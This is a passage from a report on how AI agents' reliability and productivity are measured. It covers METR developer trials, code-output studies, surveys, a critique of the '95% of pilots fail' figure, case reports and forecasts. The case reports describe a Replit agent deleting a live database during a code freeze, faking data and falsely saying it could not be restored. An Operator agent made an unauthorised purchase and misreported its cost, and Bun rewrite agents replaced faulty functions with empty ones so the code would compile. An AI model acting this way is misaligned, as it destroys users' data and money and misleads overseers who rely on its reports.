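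OpenAI could also take a random sample of researchers' requests and give each one to both a colleague and an agent. The colleague's attempt would show how long the task takes and whether anyone can do it. Including both insiders and newcomers would make the times comparable to METR's. The agent would work on a separate copy of the files until it stopped, without human intervention. People who didn't know which result came from the agent would then judge both. This would be expensive, since a hundred four-hour tasks would take 400 hours of skilled work for each group.

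OpenAI could distinguish improvements in agents from improvements in how people delegate by keeping the sampled requests and the files as they stood at the time, then running each new model on them. It would have to keep the solutions out of later models' training. It could then publish the success rates at 50% as well as 80%, the reasons for interventions, and the share of requests that the colleagues couldn't fulfil either.

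## Field experiments and surveys of users and firms

Unlike usage records, a field experiment can establish how long people would have taken without an agent, if it randomly assigns when they may use AI in their real work. METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025, when agents were far weaker than they are now.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor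 with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and they took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference in average time was 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take relative to the others, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Some of them said that AI made the work easier, and easier work may feel quicker than it is.

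Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the AI's low reliability and the developers' over-optimism about AI both contributed to the slowdown. The setting also mattered, because the projects were large and old, the developers knew them very well, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. Someone new to a small project might well have been faster with AI.

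The 19% figure is now dated, but the trial also showed how easily a study of AI and productivity can go wrong. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work, even though they took longer. A study that counted lines per hour worked would have found them roughly a quarter more productive. Some of the extra code may have been useful, because developers sometimes did more than the task required. Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring how long they took.

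### Why the second trial was harder to run

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR's February 2026 update gives these results:

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
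| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". METR reasons that the trial probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. It considers the data only very weak evidence for the size of the speedup.

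More developers than before refused to take part in METR's study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed to the refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

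A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the tenth task, the trial would show no saving. The bias should get worse as agents improve, because there will be more tasks that nobody wants to do by hand.

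Developers also found it harder to say how long each task had taken them, because they often switched to something else while an agent was running. METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't hold any back, but the trial would no longer cover work they had chosen. If it assigned each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, even more people might refuse to join.

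Reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that AI saves time, since the developers in the first trial were convinced that it did even though it slowed them down. Surveys also depend on what users believe. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value. Respondents estimated that AI was already raising the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

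### Counting finished code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should each merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The study compares each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and accounts for other trends by using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

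Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew with use until they produced about 1.5 times as many as before. The company's total output nearly doubled in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split the same work into smaller pieces.

The gain was not clearly larger after any of three major model releases. This partly supports the view that people and organisations take time to learn to use agents. However, developers chose how much to use AI, and heavy users may have gained most from better models, which would look like the benefit of practice. The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, and He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

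*Let the Agent Do It* (2026) reports that Murphy-Hill and colleagues likewise found a lasting rise in merged pull requests among Microsoft developers who adopted command-line agents. Code quality may suffer, though. In a study of open-source projects that adopted agents, described in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), projects new to AI tools produced code much faster, while those that already had AI in their code editors gained little. In both groups, automatic checks gave about 18% more warnings and the code became 39% more complex. By contrast, developers at He and colleagues' company didn't have to undo or repair merged code more often than before.

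Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a much larger figure from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree with that conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The longer code in METR's first trial casts doubt on that assumption, although extra length on that scale would explain only a small part of an eightfold rise.

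#### Losing the best model for 19 days

The export controls that interrupted the Remote Labor Index test of Claude Fable 5 also created a natural experiment. For 19 days in June 2026, nobody could use the model, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of these users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

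The share of pull requests merged within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied other model upgrades in 2026 and found that developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores did not really lead to more finished work. The merge rate is a poor test of this because it had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, the people who later used it already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the person who opened the pull request merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A better model could have written better code, or needed an hour less correction, without changing the merge rate. Weekly output had more room to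 rise, but the estimate's interval includes a gain of up to 10%, and the measure counts each pull request as one regardless of its size.

Fable 5's users opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before the model's release and 5.2 after it returned. A model that could take over much more of the work should have made a visible difference. The users' own time to choose and direct the work may have limited them more than the model's quality did.

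### How companies run their agents

Companies outside the AI industry rarely publish how they use agents. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 people who worked on agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). The main survey results cover 86 systems that were in production or on trial with real users, in fields such as finance, technology and corporate services.

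Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Many of these systems are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows than to what it calls agents. One insurance system, for example, always checked a patient's coverage first, then whether the treatment was necessary, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated environment.

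Experts, operators or users checked the output of 74% of the systems, and a second AI model judged the output of 52%, often alongside a person. Only 31 builders answered this question, so the percentages are rough. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their own agent and relied on user feedback and comparisons between versions.

Pan and colleagues report that reliability was the builders' biggest problem. In their survey, 38% of builders ranked "Core Technical Performance" first, but that category also includes robustness and the ability to serve many users. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%. The interviews give better evidence about reliability itself, because teams explained that they had restricted their agents to keep them dependable. Teams also limited the number of steps to get faster responses, so a short run doesn't always mean that a team distrusted its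 agent.

The sample probably overrepresents successful agents, because the 86 could not include any that were too unreliable to reach a trial. The researchers also found many participants through their own networks and events, and they advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for all agents. The agents typically used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are all well behind today's models. Agents at OpenAI now do far more work than people could watch, so the limit of ten steps may already be out of date for software work. OpenAI's experience is weaker evidence about insurance, where the consequences of a wrong answer may take months to appear.

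### What users worry about

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude app users to be interviewed by an AI model, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

The question was whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's hopes or values. It was not about agents or what stops people from using them at work. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count in several. The 26.7% who mentioned unreliability include many for whom it was not the main worry, since people raised 2.3 concerns on average. Concern about jobs was a better predictor of how people felt about AI overall.

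Anthropic also looked for unreliability anywhere in the interviews and found that 37% of people described unreliable AI as an obstacle to good decisions. About four in five of those people had encountered the problem themselves. Nearly half of lawyers had encountered it, yet lawyers were also the most likely to say that AI had already helped them make better decisions. People evidently keep using AI that they know makes mistakes, at least when they can check its work.

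Anthropic surveyed active users of its own product, so the survey largely missed people who had given up on AI because of its mistakes. The experiences users reported also probably came mostly from chatbots rather than agents. An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer in a chat, because the agent acts on them.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

The most repeated statistic about AI in companies is that 95% of pilot projects fail. It spread from an August Fortune article by Estrada (2025) about *The GenAI Divide*, a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Estrada wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth and that the vast majority had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss.

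Wiblin (2026), a podcaster who traced the claim back to the report, found that the 5% was a share of all the organisations studied, including those that had never run a pilot. About 60% of the organisations had looked into AI tools customised for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into use successfully. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

The report counted a tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and it didn't define "marked" or "sustained". A tool that broke even or needed a year to pay off counted as a failure. The report excluded ChatGPT and similar products from the count, although staff at more than 90% of the companies used them regularly for work.

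The sample was also very small. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found that the report gives 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. If the 5% comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. Wiblin's corrected figure is no more certain. If three out of ten pilots succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 7% to 65%.

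The report recommended agent software as the remedy, and the people who wrote it were building or selling such software. That is a reason to distrust its explanation that existing tools failed because they couldn't learn or remember. The main reason given in its own survey for pilots going no further was unwillingness to adopt new tools.

The figure shows at most that few of the organisations studied had a custom AI tool with a large, quick effect by mid-2025. It doesn't measure how often agents fail at their work. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts it with a Wharton business school report published two months later, which found that 75% of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Both results can be true, because a return can be positive long before it is marked and sustained.

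### Checking, and other brakes on deployment

An organisation may give an agent little autonomy, or not use one at all, for reasons that would remain even if the agent never made a mistake. The time spent checking its work, however, comes mostly from unreliability. In METR's first trial, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, or about 11 minutes on a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it.

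Checking can cancel out the benefit of an agent that is usually right. Suppose a clerk needs an hour to summarise a supplier's contract. Briefing an agent takes five minutes, and checking its summary takes 50, because the clerk has to read the contract anyway. The agent gets four summaries in five right, and the clerk redoes the others by hand. The average time per contract is then

5 + 50 + (0.2 × 60) = 67 minutes,

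which is seven minutes longer than doing the job without the agent. In general, an agent saves time only if briefing and checking together take less than p × h, where p is its success rate and h is the time the job takes by hand. Here the limit is 48 minutes. Even if every summary were right, a clerk who still checked them all would save only five minutes.

Suppose the agent flags a quarter of its summaries as doubtful, and all its mistakes are among them. The clerk then needs to check only those, and the average time falls to about 30 minutes even though the agent's success rate is the same. In this example, knowing which summaries to check saves far more time than having every summary right but still needing to check them all. The Princeton tests suggest that people can't yet rely on agents for such warnings.

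The person who saves time by using an AI agent may not be the one who checks its work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and people increasingly approved code without comment. Merged code didn't need more repairs. The lighter checking may have been adequate, or problems may take longer to appear.

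Security is a separate reason to limit an agent's permissions. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams gave an agent only the access rights of the employee using it, or let it read a live system but not change it. These limits guard against the agent's own mistakes, but a company would need many of them for a human contractor too. *Let the Agent Do It* cites a study in which developers wanted firm limits on what AI could do and wanted to make the consequential decisions themselves.

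Liability is harder to measure. In Anthropic's interviews, 14.7% of people raised concerns about governance, but that category includes missing laws and weak democratic oversight as well as unclear responsibility when AI causes harm. A hospital might reasonably refuse to let an agent approve treatment, even if it made fewer mistakes than the staff, because nobody had settled who would be responsible for its mistakes.

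In five of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, old software and its security rules restricted what the agent could do or where the team could use it. In a study by He and colleagues, AI raised output mainly in code repositories created since 2022 and hardly at all in older ones. Some of that difference may be unreliability, if agents make more mistakes in old code, but even a reliable agent can't do work that requires a system it can't log in to.

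Price seems to have mattered less, at least where agents replaced expensive labour. Teams told Pan and colleagues that running costs were negligible compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers. One team with a very large workload, however, found commercial models too expensive and adapted an open one to run on its own hardware. The company in He and colleagues' study did not limit its developers' spending on AI, but still took ten months to approach its target.

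## Case reports: failures and successes in open settings

Detailed accounts of single jobs are the best evidence for tracing an agent's failure from the request to the damage. Surveys can't provide that detail, though they can show how many companies distrust their agents.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes software on request. He had worked with the agent for nine days on a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted press article.

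Replit's agent could change the live database as well as the code. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which prohibited changes without permission. The database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that the agent had also faked data.

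Nobody checked the deletion before it took effect, and Lemkin found out when he returned to the project. The agent then falsely said that the data could not be restored. The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Replit did recover the data. The false report could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had accepted it and started over.

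The cause is still unclear. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as admitting to "a catastrophic error in judgment", but a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The freeze instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context after nine days of work, or the agent may have still had the instruction and not followed it. Either way, the instruction was the only thing protecting the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". If the agent had been able to reach only a test copy of the database, the same mistake would have done almost no damage.

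### Operator and the $31 eggs

Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, used a web browser by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs that could be delivered. He logged it in to grocery delivery services without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

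Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart and, without asking permission, bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, or $31.43 with tip and fees. Afterwards it reported the total as $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert.

OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and told Fowler that it had made a mistake. The job was short, so compounding errors probably don't explain the failure. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have made the request less clear, but OpenAI's own tests also gave reason to expect such failures. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, across 607 tasks. At that rate, an agent that takes ten such actions has a 57% chance of taking at least one without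 asking.

OpenAI tested Operator without its safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user for confirmation reduced the risk by about 90%. If that reduction applies equally to the serious mistakes, about one request in 200 would still result in one. A single user might accept that rate, but a service handling a million such requests a day would make about 5,000 serious mistakes.

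On Fowler's other requests, Operator booked a restaurant and changed a privacy setting but got a calendar date wrong. When it looked for a cheaper internet plan, it missed a minus sign and reported a plan that cost $13 less per month as costing $13. It gave the right total once Fowler asked for the full price, and found in the small print that the price would later go up. Misreading the screen was a recurring weakness, though a user who already suspected an error could get it corrected.

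### Anthropic's office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was supposed to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

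Claudius lost money, according to Anthropic's report of June 2025. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. Staff persuaded it to give many discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Around April 1, it claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

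Anthropic and Andon Labs mostly let this happen because they wanted to see how the agent would do. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please customers. That fits the theory that agents are weak at whatever their training left out, since an assistant rarely has to refuse a reasonable-sounding request in order to stay in business. The return of the discounts also fits Patel's complaint that agents don't learn on the job.

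In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5). It also got a system for keeping customer records, better web search, and stock lists that included what each item had cost. It had to follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to such procedures. Because the models and the tools changed together, the results can't show how much each contributed, but even a more capable model would struggle to run a shop without knowing what the stock cost.

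A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on Claude, so they may have shared a tendency to be lenient. Better tools had fixed many of the ordinary bookkeeping problems, but people could still deliberately manipulate the shop's agent. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded it to give stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

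### Why a better agent can do more damage

In tests during 2026, agents from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted on real outside systems. Weaker agents would have got stuck long before they could affect anyone else. Similarly, the agent that bought eggs by mistake could do so only because it was able to get through an online checkout.

People also give better agents more access. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one job out of 100, and each mistake costs $30. The average loss is 30 cents per job. Its successor makes a mistake in one job out of 1,000, so its owner lets it manage the company's main database, where a mistake costs $100,000. The average loss is now $100 per job, more than 300 times as much, although the agent is ten times as reliable.

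This is why Rabanser and colleagues, who cite both the Replit and the Operator incidents, treat safety as a separate limit that an agent has to meet. Greater capability doesn't have to raise the expected damage, because an owner who keeps backups and withholds permission to delete can keep the damage small even when mistakes are frequent. The expected damage rises when access grows faster than reliability, and a long run of good results tempts people to extend access.

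### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

The largest successes on record are rewrites of existing programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026. They translated all 535,496 lines, changing the program's behaviour as little as possible. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust catches many such faults before a program can run.

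About 64 agents at a time, running an early version of Claude Fable 5, wrote and reviewed code around the clock. They could save changes to their own branch of the project, but Sumner decided when the result would replace the official version. Before the main run, Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, had it write down the rules, and tested the process on three of the 1,448 files.

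The agents still went wrong repeatedly. Two minutes into the full run, they began undoing each other's work because several were using commands that affect a whole folder. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid those commands. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents replaced some faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases Sumner corrected the process, whereas someone working by hand would have corrected the code.

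At least two agents reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. The code then went through Bun's own tests, which make more than a million separate checks. Sumner also read much of the code and confirmed that the tests were really running. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, provided a small outside check of Sumner's account. He searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun, as the account implied (Willison, 2026).

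The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the finished product, so the step ran during development but not for users. In another, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded that limit. But the new version also fixes 128 faults in the old one.

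Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 6,000 hours. Even with a 40-hour half-life, an agent would have about one chance in 10^45 of completing it under the half-life model. The agents succeeded because the job consisted of thousands of short pieces rather than one unbroken run, and a compiler or a test could expose most of the mistakes.

It also came close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which agents do a long programming job without tests. Sumner had banned the agents from using the compiler while they wrote the first draft, because it was slow. None of that draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and once the program ran on the test servers, 972 test files failed, which fell to 23 two days later. This supports the view that agents manage long jobs largely by finding and fixing errors. It's weaker evidence against the training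 theory, because people who translated half a million lines without compiling them would also have produced a broken draft. The agents' skill at using error reports may also itself come from training on gradable work.

### GitHub's slower rebuild

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took a more cautious route with the software that runs its Copilot agent. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the work and wrote GitHub's account of it, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026).

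| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Duration | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without agents | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time |

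Agents wrote most of the code, but in small pieces. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), the team replaced one component per pull request and put out 135 releases during the rewrite. Users therefore ran parts of the new code long before the rest existed, and a fault in one component could surface while the change was still small. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests and mentions both automated tests and human review.

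GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other programs. Toub put in roughly three weeks of work, but that figure leaves out the teammates' time, so nobody can calculate from it how much labour the agents saved. No person read all 800,000 lines. The evidence for the code's quality is the tests, partial review and the absence of serious complaints so far.

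The success fits the context theory too, since most of what the agents needed to know was in the old code.

### What the successful projects had in common

Both teams had a working program to copy, so they didn't have to decide what the software should do, which is the kind of judgement agents have the most trouble with. Engineer's Codex points out that agents still miss the old program's undocumented behaviour. Several of Bun's 19 faults were of this kind.

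They could also test the copy against the original. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version without changes. A team whose tests depend on the old language would have to translate those too, and if an agent makes the same mistake in both the program and its test, the test may still pass.

Finally, experts were monitoring the work. Sumner had written the first version of Bun alone and could recognise an empty function as a cheat. Lemkin, by contrast, relied on the agent for the technical work and at first had only the agent's claim about whether the data could be recovered. Expertise matters most when an agent reports success or failure, because someone has to judge whether the report is true.

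A smaller project suggests that these conditions work together. One engineer used agents to reproduce most of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, in about a week for $1,100. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* reports that the project's own account lists four preconditions, including a well-specified target, and states that if any one is missing, "this doesn't work nearly as well".

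Having an existing program to copy helps agents, but they can work without one. In a project OpenAI describes, agents built a product of about a million lines of code in five months, with no human-written code to start from. Three engineers steered the work at first and merged about 1,500 pull requests. Because people made decisions throughout, the project is evidence that agents can build something large and new under close direction, but not that they could have decided what to build.

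Old software without good tests may be the hardest setting for agents. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, Osmani (2026) warns that unsupervised agents in such code may produce something that "works" but has the wrong design, because other teams' expectations and past workarounds aren't recorded anywhere in the project. The login repair described at the start is such a job.

### What case reports cannot show

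These cases can't be used to estimate failure or success rates, because the total number of attempts is unknown. Replit's agent deleted one database, but the reports don't include the number of sessions that ended without damage. A growing number of incidents wouldn't prove that agents were getting worse, because people also use them more every month. Two successful rewrites don't show how often rewrites succeed either, because a team that spends $150,000 on agents and ends up with unusable code has little reason to write about it.

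The cases are also famous because they are striking. An agent that buys the right eggs at the right price, or finishes a routine repair in an hour, doesn't make the news. The typical job, which goes fairly well and needs some correction, is missing from both the failures and the successes.

Secondhand accounts of incidents add errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-written entry in a register of AI incidents, lists permanent data loss as a result, although Replit recovered the data. Counts of severe incidents based on such registers include mistakes like this one.

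Companies choose what to report about themselves. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was using his employer's unreleased model, which he discloses. GitHub sells the agent it used for its rebuild. The main facts are probably right, because both also published their mistakes and anyone can inspect Bun's code. The estimates of how long people would have taken are much less certain, because they come from the same engineers and nobody did the work by hand for comparison.

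Microsoft has published a more complete record of its use of GitHub's coding agent on the core code of .NET, its platform for building software. In the ten months from May 2025, the agent opened 878 pull requests and developers merged 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev. The summary gives the success rate as 67.9%, presumably leaving out requests that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for removing and tidying old code and 54.5% for making code faster. It rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave the agent proper instructions for setting up the project, although other things may have changed in the same months. These figures include work that people corrected before merging, so the agent must have completed a smaller share without help.

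## Forecasts of when robust agency will arrive

Forecasters have given dates from 2027 to the mid-2030s for agents that can replace skilled workers. They disagree partly because they are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather have this AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. An easier milestone is the Automated Coder, which a company would value more than all its human software engineers. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters,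 had a median date of mid-2028 for the Automated Coder.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, also concerns AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might fail to meet it.

Two other forecasts relate more closely to ordinary office work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that people should expect a "decade of agents" before they could treat an agent like an employee or an intern. Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks agents' main shortcoming is that they can't learn on the job, gave a 50% chance in 2025 that AI would be able to do so by 2032.

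| Event | What would count | Date given | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long task | An agent completes half of the self-contained tasks that take a person 167 hours | Mid-2027 | METR's trend, extended below |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company prefers AI alone to the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
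| Automated AI researcher | AI carries out research projects by itself | March 2028 (a goal) | OpenAI |
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 (median in April 2026) | AI Futures Project |
| Nearly automated AI research | AI can do 99% of the work | 2032 (median) | METR |
| Learning on the job | AI picks up a white-collar job as a person would | 2032 (even odds) | Patel |
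| Agent as an employee | People can give it work as they would an intern | About 2035 | Karpathy |

An automated researcher could arrive well before robust agency, because a laboratory can run the same experiment many times, discard the failures and keep the one result that holds up, whereas a company can't do that with an agent that pays its suppliers. But AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would presumably also be dependable, so the second forecast by Lifland and colleagues is the boldest in the table.

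### Extending METR's trend

A simple way to get a date is to assume that time horizons will keep growing at their present rate. The wait is then

doubling time × log2(target length / current horizon).

Faisal reports a current horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If 40 hours is the horizon at 50% success, the horizon would reach a work-month of 167 hours after 2.1 doublings, or about 7 months, and a work-year of 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

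Agents take longer to reach higher success rates on tasks of a given length. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length about 8 months after the 50% horizon does. Under the half-life model, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon and reaches the same length 22 months after it.

The forecast's starting point may also be too high. OpenAI's records of its researchers' requests implied a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours in October, and starting from that figure adds 15 months to the forecast. That horizon had been doubling about every 5.1 months, more slowly than METR's.

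| Assumptions | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours now, 50% success | 7 months (mid-2027) | 20 months (mid-2028) |
| 40 hours now, 80% success | 16 months (early 2028) | 29 months (spring 2029) |
| 40 hours now, 99% success | 29 months (spring 2029) | 42 months (mid-2030) |
| 2.2 hours now, 50% success | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 35 months (autumn 2029) |
| 2.2 hours now, 99% success | 44 months (summer 2030) | 57 months (autumn 2031) |
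| 2.2 hours now, 99% success, doubling every 5.1 months | 63 months (early 2032) | 81 months (summer 2033) |

Requiring 99% success instead of 50% moves the date more than any other change to a single assumption. The 22-month delay could be too short, because the logistic and Weibull curves drawn earlier through METR's first figures for GPT-5 would give delays of about 29 and 33 months.

The starting point may matter less than the table suggests. If OpenAI's software estimated how long a task would take someone who already knew the code, 2.2 hours could equal 11 to 40 hours for the newcomers whose work METR times. The delay would then be at most 7 months, and possibly zero.

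For distant targets, though, the doubling time matters more than either. Going from 2.2 hours at 50% success to a work-year at 99% takes about 16 doublings. That would take under five years if each doubling took 3.6 months, but more than nine years at the seven months METR first estimated.

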